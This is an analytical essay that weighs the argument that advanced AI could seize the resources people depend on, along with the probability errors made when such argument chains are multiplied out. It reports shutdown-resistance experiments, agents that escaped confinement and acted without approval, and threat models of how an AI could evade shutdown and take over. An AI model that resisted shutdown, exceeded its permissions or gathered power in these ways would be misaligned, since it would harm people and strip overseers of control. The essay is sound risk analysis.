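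Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modeled an agent in a universe divided into regions. At each moment the agent chooses an action in every region. Actions consume resources and sometimes release others, which the agent can use elsewhere. The agent tries to maximize its total utility, which is the sum of the utility it gets from each region. Suppose people live in a region the agent is indifferent to. If stripping that region yields more resources than it uses up, and the agent can turn the surplus into utility elsewhere, then leaving the region alone is never its best strategy.

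In a toy universe made up of a workshop and a village, an agent cares only about the number of paperclips in the workshop. Each paperclip takes one unit of material. Dismantling the village uses two units and yields ten, so the agent can make eight more paperclips by dismantling it. If the agent also valued the intact village as much as five paperclips, it would still dismantle it, but if it valued the village as much as nine, it would leave it alone.

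The proof does not assume malice, and it applies to any goal that more material would help achieve. But it does assume that the agent is indifferent to the village, and whether real AI systems would be indifferent to people is a large part of the dispute. It also assumes that the agent optimizes perfectly. If the villagers could fight back, dismantling the village would take more than two units, and if it took more than ten, the agent would have no reason to do it.

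In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked more broadly what agents would do across all the goals they might have. They used a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They defined a state's power as, roughly, the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. A state therefore has more power if the agent can reach many outcomes from it than if it can reach only a few.

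Suppose an agent can let itself be switched off, which leads to a single final state, or stay on and choose among three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, each representing a possible goal. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of them, so a perfectly rational agent would stay on for the other 18, or 75%. If staying on gave it a choice of 999 states, it would stay on for 99.9% of possible goals.

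The theorem generalizes this kind of counting to cases where the options that follow one choice include a copy of all the options that follow another. If we reshuffle any set of rewards among the states in every possible way, the choice with more options is better in at least as many arrangements as the other choice is. The results about shutdown also require the agent to care about the distant future nearly as much as the present.

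This result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for real AI. The agent sees everything and always acts optimally, which no trained system does. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later extended the results to many decision-makers that aren't optimal. The counting also gives every arrangement of rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose what to train for. Finally, the percentage depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the agent cares about the state of the world, and the world could be in three different states after the agent is switched off, then "off" counts as three outcomes instead of one, and the 75% falls to 50%.

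The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the same question in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He asked which choices rationality would make more likely if an agent's basic desires were picked at random. He found that the agent would tend to leave less to chance, keep its present desires, and prefer choices that leave more choices open later. He didn't find tendencies toward the other items on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources. Intuitively, a random desire is as likely to be for a world in which the agent owns little as for one in which it owns a lot. He concluded that the tendencies he found give at best weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

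An obvious reply is that nobody picks goals at random. Companies want AI agents that make money, win customers and finish long projects, and resources help with all of these. Thompson, an economist, notes that developers might even train models to acquire resources, because it makes them more useful. But the same reply weakens the support that Turner's theorem gives the argument. Developers also train models to obey instructions, respect property and accept being switched off. If goals come from training, we learn little by counting possible goals, and we need to know what training actually produces.

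Even if training produces agents that tend to keep their options open, the third step still requires what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent that avoids being switched off or asks for a larger budget seeks power in Turner's sense without taking anything people need.

The step also requires an agent that never has enough resources, and whether an agent is like this depends on its goal. Suppose an AI has to make exactly 1,000 paperclips, and each unit of resources halves its chance of failure. The fifth unit raises its chance of success by about 3 percentage points, and the tenth by about 0.1. Every further unit helps a little, so if taking resources had no downside, the agent would keep taking them even though its goal is modest. But if seizing each unit carries a 1% risk that people retaliate and ruin the project, it should stop after six. An AI that wants as many paperclips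 as possible has no such stopping point, because at the same 1% risk it would seize anything that raised its output by slightly more than 1%.

This example suggests that modest goals protect people only as long as seizing resources is risky for the AI. If an AI were so capable that the risk fell to one in a billion, even the version with the modest goal would keep seizing resources for a long time. Developers could try to build agents that stop once success is likely enough, rather than agents that keep trying to make it more certain. Nobody knows whether this disposition would survive the training that produces far more capable systems.

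### What tests and incidents show about AI goals

Experiments with existing models can give some indication of what training produces, which can't be derived from the theorems. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of easy math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working, some even after being explicitly told to allow it. Omohundro had predicted this kind of behavior with the example of the chess-playing robot.

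A less alarming explanation is that the models misjudged which of two conflicting instructions mattered more, finishing the problems or accepting the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, repeated the experiment with instructions that clearly put the shutdown first, and the models complied. This suggests that the models weren't determined to survive, though the original behavior could still be harmful because people often give unclear instructions.

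By 2026 the evidence also included real incidents. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes reports from that summer that groups of AI agents built by leading companies had escaped confinement and caused disruption on the public internet, often without the companies' knowledge. AI Forecast Ledger records an Anthropic report on unintended actions by its model Claude. These included submitting incomplete visa applications through a real government website and giving the police a false tip about a homicide.

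In *主張：「超知能」近づく*, an opinion article in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, Gebru and Bender argue that the hacking incidents were security failures, and that talk of runaway models shifts the blame from companies to their products. They are right that better security might have prevented much of the damage. But the weak security that let the agents out doesn't explain why they did things their developers hadn't asked for.

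The incidents fairly directly support one part of the third step, since they show that developers already use agents that sometimes cross limits to pursue a goal nobody approved. They support the rest of the step much less. None of the agents in these accounts kept gathering resources after finishing its task, and a model that breaks a rule to complete an assignment has a natural stopping point. Today's models may also be poor guides to far more capable systems trained very differently.

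A more informative test would give agents long projects and access to more money and computing power than they need. If they regularly gathered the surplus, hid it, and kept doing so despite clear instructions to stop, across many unrelated tasks, the third step would look much more probable. It would look less probable if increasingly capable models left the surplus alone even when they believed nobody was watching. Researchers would have to account for the possibility that a model may behave better when it recognizes a test.

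### Failure to stop it

Physical industry limits how quickly an AI system could take resources on a large scale, because software can't generate electricity or smelt steel by itself. In *The Industrial Explosion*, written for the research nonprofit Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) tried to estimate those limits and described three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which Davidson and Hadshar thought could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, doubling in number about once a year with present physical technology. In the third, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

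These doubling times greatly affect how much warning people get. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts. Suppose an AI system starts with one-thousandth of that, or 20 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. It needs ten doublings to match current world use, which would take ten years at one doubling a year but only twenty weeks at one every two weeks. Thirteen more doublings would bring it to roughly all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

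People would suffer well before that point. Nuclear plants producing 1,000 terawatts, or fifty times the world's present energy use, would release about 2 watts of heat per square meter of the Earth's surface. That is about half the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

Davidson and Hadshar's faster stages depend on technology that nobody has built, and even yearly doubling assumes that mines, chip factories and power lines can all grow together. If any one of them grew more slowly, it would hold back the rest. A ten-year expansion of robot factories would be impossible to hide, and governments could refuse land, cut off electricity or destroy the machines. That is probably the strongest reason to think people would stop an AI system that tried to take over the world's resources by building factories.

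But an AI system might not need to build much. Under the definition used here, a resource catastrophe could involve power stations and farmland that already exist. The more of these people let AI systems run, the less the systems have to seize. People might also be strong enough to stop an AI system and still not do it. In one of Thompson's models, an AI that wants zinc can buy it or steal it, and people can respond to theft with a sanction, such as a fine or a limit on its electricity. The AI buys the zinc if it expects the sanction, but people will impose the sanction only if doing so harms them less than the theft does. If an AI system runs a country's hospitals and siphons off a small amount of power, switching it off may do more harm than letting it continue, and people would face the same choice at the next small theft.

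Recent experience gives some support to each side. Companies often didn't know what their agents were doing in the summer of 2026, which is a bad sign for early detection. But those agents caused disruption, not a catastrophe, and Anthropic responded to its own findings by cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. This step assumes a system that far outperforms people at strategy and persuasion, and nobody has had to stop one. People might also have help from other AI systems, provided those systems were trustworthy.

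Realistic exercises would help settle some of this. A company could instruct one team's agents to secretly divert computing power, then see whether another team catches them and how long it takes to shut them down without breaking anything important. For the physical steps, the main thing to measure is how quickly robots and the factories that make them double in number.

### Catastrophic loss

Thompson argues that it isn't obvious people would die if an AI system took resources they depend on. He asks whether an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and is too strong to punish would gain by taking everything.

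In his central case, people make zinc and have nowhere to flee. The AI can take everything now, or it can take a share each year and leave people enough to keep producing. Let *S* be what it gets from taking everything in the first year, *s* what it gets in each later year if it does so, and *T* what it gets every year by taking only a share. The number *δ*, between zero and one, is how much the AI values a payoff one year later compared with the same payoff now. It does better to take only a share if

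δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 10, the AI prefers to leave people a share when *δ* is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects a digital system with no natural lifespan to be patient, so it would usually meet this condition. On this view, it would act like a far-sighted autocrat who limits taxes because ruined subjects produce little to tax. Carlsmith had noted that AI systems designed to care only about the short term have less reason to gather resources for later use. Thompson adds that this design might backfire, because a powerful short-term system would also have less reason to leave people anything.

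Thompson also considers other protections. If several AI systems controlled different territories, people might move to the one that took the least, which would give each system a reason to take less. If an AI had only one chance to steal, people could choose to produce only what they needed to survive, so the AI would have to pay in advance for anything more. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI, no credible sanctions and nowhere for people to go.

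All of this depends on the AI wanting something that people produce. In the formula, *s* is low because production collapses once the AI has taken everything. But if the AI could use the same land and electricity to run its own machines, *s* might be as high as 30 or 40. The condition would then require *δ* to be at least 1, which is impossible, so even a sensible and very patient AI would take everything.

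Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. The AI might do better to use its computers on engineering problems and leave the zinc to people. This explains why the AI might trade with people who already have what they need to live, but it doesn't show that their work is worth more to the AI than the land, water and energy that keep them alive. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. They could still pull plows, but feeding them cost farmers more than running a tractor.

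Even if Thompson is right, his argument mostly concerns whether people die. People who live permanently under an AI autocrat, with a guaranteed share of what they produce, have still lost control of their future, and that counts as a resource catastrophe. His argument would make the outcome less terrible without making this step much less likely. The step is more likely to fail because the loss turns out to be limited and reversible. For instance, an AI system might take a region's power supply for a week, with no deaths, before people take it back. The most important evidence here would be whether AI systems and robots can run a whole supply chain, from mines to power stations, without human workers, because until they can, an AI that harms people also harms itself.

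### The state of the evidence

| Step | Main support | Main doubt | What would change the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Time horizons double about every 3.6 months, and decades remain before 2070. | Models do much worse on open-ended work than on tasks a computer can check. | Progress, or a long stall, on work that only experts can judge |
| Far greater capability | AI already speeds up AI research, by METR's estimate substantially. | Ideas may become harder to find, and experiments and chips may hold research back. | Whether the speedup keeps growing without faster growth in computing power |
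| Goals that call for unlimited resources | Resources help with many goals, and agents sometimes cross limits to reach unapproved ends. | The theorems don't show what training produces, and no reported incident shows an agent that never has enough. | Whether agents gather resources they don't need, against clear instructions |
| Failure to stop it | Companies have missed what their agents were doing, and people may hand over control of key systems. | Large-scale industry grows slowly and visibly, which gives people time to act. | Containment exercises, and the doubling time of robot factories |
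| Catastrophic loss | A system that can replace human workers gains little by leaving them resources. | A system that needs human workers gains by keeping them alive, and some losses are reversible. | Whether machines can run whole supply chains without people |

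## Checking whether the steps depend on one another

The steps can affect one another, so evidence about each step is not enough to establish how probable the whole chain is. Multiplying five estimates that each look sensible can give a probability several times too low, or sometimes too high.

### Multiplying the wrong numbers

The most common mistake is to multiply unconditional probabilities, as in the commuter example, and the wording of the resource argument makes this mistake easy. Suppose someone thinks each of the five steps has an 80% chance, given that all the earlier ones have happened. The whole chain is then 33% likely.

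Now suppose we ask the same person how likely it is that, by the end of 2070, people will have failed to stop an AI system from taking resources they depend on. That can happen only if the first three steps have happened too, so a consistent answer is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%. If we asked about all five steps this way, the person would answer 80%, 64%, 51%, 41% and 33%. The last answer is already the probability of the whole chain. Multiplying all five gives 3.5%, which is too low because it counts the doubt about the first step five times, the doubt about the second four times, and so on.

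### A common cause

A common cause can link steps even if none of them contains another. Suppose the world is either "hard" or "easy", depending on how hard it is to control advanced AI, and we think the two are equally likely. Each of five steps has a probability of 0.8 in the hard world and 0.2 in the easy one. If we knew which world we were in, learning that one step had happened would not change the probabilities of the others.

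We don't know, so each step on its own has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is 0.5. Multiplying five of these gives 3.1%.

Consider 100,000 imagined worlds, half hard and half easy. All five steps happen in 32.8% of the 50,000 hard worlds, or 16,384, and in 0.032% of the 50,000 easy worlds, or 16. The true figure is therefore 16,400 worlds, or 16.4%, more than five times the figure that assumes independence.

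The chain rule gives the same answer if we update the probability that the world is hard after each step. The first step happens four times as often in hard worlds as in easy ones, so once it has happened, the odds are four to one that the world is hard.

| Step | Chance that the world is hard, given the earlier steps | Probability of the step, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
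| 2 | 80% | 0.68 |
| 3 | 94% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.79 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.80 |

No step causes another in this example. Each step matters to the next only as evidence about the kind of world we live in.

Several facts could each affect more than one step of the resource argument. If developers can't control which goals training produces, they are more likely to create a system that seeks unlimited resources, and people will have fewer trustworthy AI systems to help stop it. Fast progress makes it more likely that far more capable systems will exist by 2070 and leaves less time to prepare for them. If robots can run mines and power stations, an AI system can take resources faster and depends less on the people who used to do that work.

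How strongly one step depends on another varies with how the disaster happens. An AI system would need to gain access to the power grid to seize it, but not if people had already put the system in charge of the grid. For this reason, Sienicki and Sienicki warn against a universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors.

People's estimates for different steps also tend to be positively correlated. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave their own probabilities for his six premises, which form 15 pairs. For 13 of the pairs, reviewers who gave one premise a higher probability tended to give the other a higher one too. If each pair were equally likely to be positively or negatively correlated, 13 or more would be positively correlated only 0.4% of the time.

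That calculation proves little, because it treats the 15 correlations as independent. They all come from the same six sets of numbers, so if the first premise goes with the second and the second with the third, the first will often go with the third as well. Correlated opinions also don't show that the events are correlated, since some reviewers may simply be gloomier than others about everything. But correlated opinions do matter when combining the reviewers' estimates. Suppose one reviewer gives 0.8 to each of five steps and another gives 0.2 to each. If we multiply each reviewer's numbers and then average the two results, we get 16.4%. If we average their numbers for each step first and then multiply, we get 3.1%, just as in the hard and easy worlds.

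### Limits that hold under any dependence

Often we can't say how strongly the steps depend on one another, but their unconditional probabilities still limit the joint probability. It can't be higher than the probability of the least likely step, because all the steps happen only if that one does. It also can't be lower than the sum of the probabilities minus (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of steps. If that result is negative, the lower limit is zero.

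Suppose an argument has five steps, each with a probability of 0.9, so each fails 10% of the time. If no two steps ever fail together, one of them fails 50% of the time, and all five happen the other 50%. If the steps always fail together, all five happen 90% of the time. The joint probability is therefore between 50% and 90%, and it is 59% if the steps are independent. With ten such steps, the range is 0% to 90%, and the probability under independence is 35%.

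In the 2016 US presidential election, for example, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 23.0% chance of winning Pennsylvania and a 16.5% chance of winning Wisconsin. Multiplying these gives a 3.8% chance of winning both, but that is correct only if the two results were independent. Depending on how they were related, the chance could have been anywhere from 0% to 16.5%. Trump won both states and Michigan. Chance's *Epic Fail?* criticizes a calculation that treated the three results as independent, although FiveThirtyEight explicitly assumed that they were not.

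When the steps are less probable, the limits are often too wide to help. For the five steps at 0.5 in the hard and easy worlds, the limits are 0% and 50%. They are still useful for checking whether estimates are consistent. For example, someone who gives each of five steps a 90% chance cannot consistently give the whole chain 30%, however the steps depend on one another.

### When an earlier step makes a later one less likely

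Dependence can also make a total too high. The most important case for AI is a visible near miss that frightens people into acting.

Suppose people would fail to stop a dangerous AI system 60% of the time if it came without warning, but only 20% of the time if a weaker system had already tried something similar. If the chance of such a warning is 25%, the overall chance of failure is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6, or 50%. But warnings are more likely in a world where training tends to produce systems that take resources. If the chance of a warning in that world is 75%, the chance of failure there is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6, or 30%. Using 50% instead of 30% for the fourth step would make the total two-thirds too high.

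However, a near miss can also be evidence in the other direction. The third step requires a far more capable system to be in use and trying to take resources that people depend on. If that happens after a near miss, somebody deployed the system despite the warning. The response to the near miss was therefore probably weak, which makes another failure more likely. A near miss may make the chain less likely to reach the fourth step but leave people in a worse position if it does.

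Many critics of the catastrophe argument assume that people would respond in time. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this reasoning from articles and interviews and call it the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker put it most briefly, saying that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one. Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would need people to supply its energy and chips until the whole economy was automated, and that people could change course at many points before then. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off.

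In the reconstructed argument, people have at least five chances to intervene. They can decide not to build a superintelligence, keep control of the resources it needs, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down. The last four come after the superintelligence exists. If each independently had a 50% chance of stopping it, it would get past all four about 6% of the time.

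Swoboda and colleagues doubt that these four checkpoints would work, and their reasons all point to one cause, which is that the system would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking. Such a system could make money on financial markets, break into military networks, and keep copies of itself in many places. It could also become so much a part of power grids and banking that shutting it down would do widespread damage. If the same abilities determine whether the system gets past each checkpoint, it could get past all four as much as 50% of the time.

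In their reply, they assume the system has all these abilities, because they start from Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in virtually every domain. A system that is brilliant at persuasion but mediocre at hacking might pass one checkpoint and fail the next. Even a system that had outwitted everybody would need time to build factories and power stations. So the four checkpoints probably share a cause without being a single checkpoint, and if we accept a 50% chance at each, the probability of passing all four is between 6% and 50%.

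Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence is more promising. To use it, people would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to prevent it. Models sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted, and competing companies have a reason to play down the risk. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in AI development in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Recognition and cooperation also depend on each other, since people who can't agree that a system is dangerous are unlikely to agree to stop it.

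### The multiple-stage fallacy

A well-known warning about multiplying probabilities comes from an election forecast. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded FiveThirtyEight, wrote that Donald Trump would have to survive "six stages of doom" to win the Republican presidential nomination. The stages were an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame at the party convention. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying the six chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 2%.

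By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. With the two remaining stages at 50% each, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Yudkowsky made the forecast his main example of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists many stages, gives each a probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. He thought the fallacy usually involved three faults.

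The first is using unconditional probabilities. Yudkowsky guessed that Silver had pictured the Trump of 2015 trying to collect delegates, instead of a Trump who had already won the early contests. He added that people who know the rule still find it hard to follow, because imagining a surprise changes their opinions less than living through one. An experiment by Aina, Amelio and Bruett (2024) gives this some support. Participants treated hypothetical information as less informative than it was, and their beliefs departed significantly from what probability theory requires.

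In the example of the hard and easy worlds, suppose someone tries to use conditional probabilities but raises the probability of each later step only half as far as they should, to 0.59, 0.63, 0.645 and 0.65. With 0.5 for the first step, the probability of all five steps comes to 7.8%, about half of the correct 16.4%.

The second fault Yudkowsky identifies is ignoring other routes to the outcome. He didn't think it was critical to Silver's forecast, but Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later account of the same idea, points out that Trump never had to survive the endgame, because he won enough delegates beforehand to avoid a fight at the convention.

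The third fault is a preference for middling probabilities, which Nielsen's readers had noticed. To get close to the markets' 75%, the last two stages needed probabilities of about 90% and 80%, which would have seemed too confident to anyone who had read about overconfidence. Yudkowsky added that a motivated skeptic will be tempted to list more stages, and concluded that people shouldn't use the method at all.

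One surprising result can't support a conclusion that strong. Something with a 2% chance happens 2% of the time, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver later noted how hard it is to judge a forecast by a single event. He still concluded that his early forecasts had been overconfident, mainly because he had used educated guesses instead of a statistical model. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver thought there was too little history for a model, since the present nomination process dates only from 1972. In early January 2016, before anyone had voted, Silver was giving Trump a 12% or 13% chance. At least four stages remained, and 50% for each would have implied no more than about 6%, so Silver had apparently stopped relying on that calculation.

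*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) gives a better reason to distrust the original 2% estimate for Trump. Seventeen candidates were running, and each faced hurdles much like his. If each had a 2% chance, their chances would add up to only 34%, when they should total 100% because one of them had to win. Anyone could have found this problem in August 2015, before any votes were cast. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam thought the main fault was ignoring the dependence between stages. The strengths that help a candidate through one stage also help in the next, and winning brings momentum.

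### In defense of multiplying

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman (2016) pointed out that his probabilities were conditional. For example, his estimate of the chance that his cryonics organization would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed first. He had also looked for other routes to revival and found none likely enough to matter.

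Kaufman did agree that it is very hard to imagine yourself in a world where several unlikely things have gone right. An anonymous reader of Yudkowsky's post gave an example. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3% chance that getting someone frozen and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become big and successful. In that case, most of the later obstacles would be smaller too. The reader doubted that Kaufman had allowed for every dependence of this kind among his roughly 30 probabilities.

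To show that the method can work, Kaufman cited businesses that estimate how many potential customers will buy something by multiplying the proportions who get through each stage. He reported that this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can count how many of the people who reached one stage went on to the next, so its numbers are conditional from the start, whereas nobody has such counts for the later steps of the AI argument.

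The chain rule itself still holds for any number of steps. Some readers of Yudkowsky's post disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss a calculation for having many stages without finding a mistake in it.

People have also made the opposite error in many experiments. In Maya Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between gambles on a single event and on a series of events. Their choices suggested that their estimates for a series were too close to the probabilities of its individual events. For example, winning seven times in a row with a 90% chance each time has a probability of only 48%, but the 90% makes it look safer than a coin toss. People therefore overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

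Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, had 29 students learn the proportions of solid and striped marbles in five boxes by watching samples. They then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once. Their estimates were on average 18 percentage points too high, and still 17 points too high after they had seen twice as many samples. In a second experiment, reminding people of the separate probabilities reduced the error.

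Nilsson and colleagues found that most people seemed to average the two probabilities, giving the lower one more weight, instead of multiplying them. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8 and the lower one gets four-fifths of the weight, the result is 0.56, but the correct answer is 0.40. Marbles from separate boxes are independent, unlike the steps of the AI argument. But Beyth-Marom, in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, also tested one-off events, some of them causally linked, and people's estimates were still too high.

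These experiments are compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint. The participants judged a combination of events directly, whereas Silver estimated the stages and then multiplied them. People may well overestimate a chain when they judge it as a whole and underestimate it when they multiply their estimates of its parts. If so, someone who gets 30% by judging the whole and 3% by multiplying has some reason to consider a figure in between. But the evidence for the overestimate is much better, since it comes from many experiments, while Yudkowsky offered two examples.

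### A 0.4% estimate for 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, tried hard to avoid these faults. They estimated the chance that, by 2043, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a person costs. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were met.

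| Condition, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms. | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do. | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person. | 16% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers. | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively. | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress. | 70% |
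| AI itself does not cause a delay. | 90% |
| War does not derail progress. | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress. | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress. | 95% |

The ten factors multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated" to give a low number, but deny that they used unconditional probabilities by mistake. They assumed that a world on track for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the world does today. They also included ways that progress toward AGI could make other steps less likely. A country that saw a rival inventing AGI might fear for its economy and its army and start a war, and governments would be more likely to regulate computers that threatened people's jobs.

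The last five conditions are still hard to interpret. Their probabilities are conditional on people having already built the robots, chips and power stations by 2043. A war or depression bad enough to prevent this has therefore probably not happened, so the five probabilities, which multiply to 38%, should be much closer to one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that another order might make more sense, with the technical steps conditional on avoiding these disasters. That would justify the multiplication if they had estimated the technical steps on that basis. But even removing the last five probabilities altogether would less than triple the total, to 1.1%.

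A more important link is between the cost step and the step for chips and power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that today's hardware is about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and will improve no more than about a hundredfold. The cost condition is therefore likely to hold only if AGI needs roughly a thousandth of the computation that they attribute to a brain. In that case AGI would also need far fewer chips, and they say that manufacturing will be easy if few are needed. Their 46% for chips and power then looks too low, though raising it to 80% brings the overall probability only to 0.7%.

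An estimate of 16% for the cost condition limits the total probability to at most 16%, even if everything else were certain. The dispute is therefore mostly about that estimate and whether AGI has to work like a brain.

Suppose AI progress since 2023 convinced us that the algorithms were certain to arrive. Replacing the first 60% with 100% would raise the total from 0.4% to 0.67%. But progress that fast should also change our minds about how quickly AI can learn, how much computation it needs, and whether it can help design chips and robots. Updating only the first of the ten numbers would repeat the mistake that Yudkowsky saw in Silver's forecast. The 0.4% is also weak evidence about the first step of the resource argument, which requires neither robots nor a low price and has a deadline of 2070.

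### A 2.6% estimate for catastrophe

A second example comes from an exchange between Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who writes under that name, and Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Bulldog named five ways that people might escape being killed or disempowered by an AI with the wrong goals. He gave each a probability, assuming the others had failed:

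- People never build superintelligent agents (10%).
- Roughly the present methods of training turn out to give AI acceptable goals (70%).
- More sophisticated methods do so (70%).
- A frightening near miss leads people to shut the dangerous AI down (60%).
- The AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The catastrophe requires all five to fail, which gives

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

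or 2.6%. Bulldog didn't find this reassuring, and thought the world should do much more to reduce the risk.

Harms replied that calling the probabilities conditional doesn't make them so. Bulldog's hopes for present methods rested on training AI in many situations and reading its written reasoning, and he listed both again among his more sophisticated methods. But if the present methods have failed, we should suppose that this kind of training was not enough. Harms thought it would be more natural to combine the two escapes into one with the 91% chance of success that Bulldog's numbers imply, which is a much more striking claim.

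Harms is right about the overlap, and it could change the total a great deal. If the chance that the more sophisticated methods fail is 60% instead of 30%, the total doubles to 5.2%. If a world that has failed twice to control its AI also fails to respond to near misses 70% of the time instead of 40%, the total rises further, to 9.1%. Bulldog could answer that an obvious failure of present methods would attract money and talent to the search for better ones. This dependence would work in the other direction and make the 30% more reasonable. As long as he keeps his first two numbers, the total can't exceed 27%, however strong the dependence is.

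Harms also objected to Bulldog's appeal to an "outside view" on each step, which in practice means giving each step a number that seems reasonable for an uncertain question. Suppose someone estimates the chance that humanity will survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and, lacking a better number, answers 99% every time. Multiplied together, these answers imply a 63% chance that humanity does not survive. Splitting the question makes the risk look larger here, as it does in Carlsmith's positive version of his premises.

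Harms then split Bulldog's 60% for near misses in a similar way. For a near miss to save people, Harms wrote, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, join forces, win, and ban the technology more or less permanently. At 80% each, that comes to 33%. But these conditions depend on one another too. A disaster that killed thousands of people would be hard to miss and would also make it easier to agree on a ban. Splitting the stage usefully showed how many conditions the 60% depends on, but the 33% is no more reliable than the 60%.

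### A checklist for dependence

The following checks use only the list of steps and the estimates for them.

1. Before estimating a step, write a few sentences about the world in which all the earlier steps have happened. Say who has power, what people have seen, and why the earlier steps turned out as they did. If the estimate would be the same without this description, it is probably unconditional.
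2. Look for facts that would change the probability of more than one step, such as how hard it is to control AI. Estimate the whole chain separately for each version of the fact, then average the totals, giving more weight to the more likely versions.
3. Write the reasons for each estimate next to it. If the same reason appears twice, ask whether the failure of an earlier safeguard has already shown it to be weak.
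4. For each step, ask who would notice it and what they would do. Then ask what it would mean if the next step happened anyway.
5. Suppose half of the steps have already happened, and ask what odds you would accept on the rest. If these are much better than the product of the remaining probabilities, at least one of those probabilities is too low.
6. Estimate a pair of steps in both orders. In the commuter's record, the probability of rain times the probability of a late bus given rain is 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18. The probability of a late bus times the probability of rain given a late bus is 0.25 × 0.72, which is also 0.18. If two estimates of the same pair disagree, at least one of the four numbers is wrong.
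7. Estimate the unconditional probability of each step as well, and check that the total lies between the limits those numbers set.
8. Apply the same method to the rival outcomes. If only one of them can happen and one of them must, their probabilities should add up to 100%.

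## Counting the routes the list leaves out

The five steps describe one way a resource catastrophe could happen. Anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention needs the probability that it happens in any way, which is at least as high as the probability that all five steps occur and could be much higher.

### Adding routes together

Suppose one route to a catastrophe has a probability of 5%, another 3% and another 2%. In 1,000 imagined worlds, they happen in 50, 30 and 20 worlds. Adding these gives 100 worlds, or 10%, but if the 5% and 3% routes both happen in 10 of the worlds, the sum counts those 10 twice. For two routes, the correct rule is

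P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

With more routes, it is easier to put them in order and count each world only under the first route that happens in it:

P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B and not A) + P(C and neither A nor B)

The total depends on how much the routes overlap.

| Overlap | Probability of at least one route |
|---|---|
| The 3% and 2% routes happen only in worlds where the 5% route does. | 5% |
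| The routes are independent. | 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 9.7% |
| No two routes ever happen together. | 10% |

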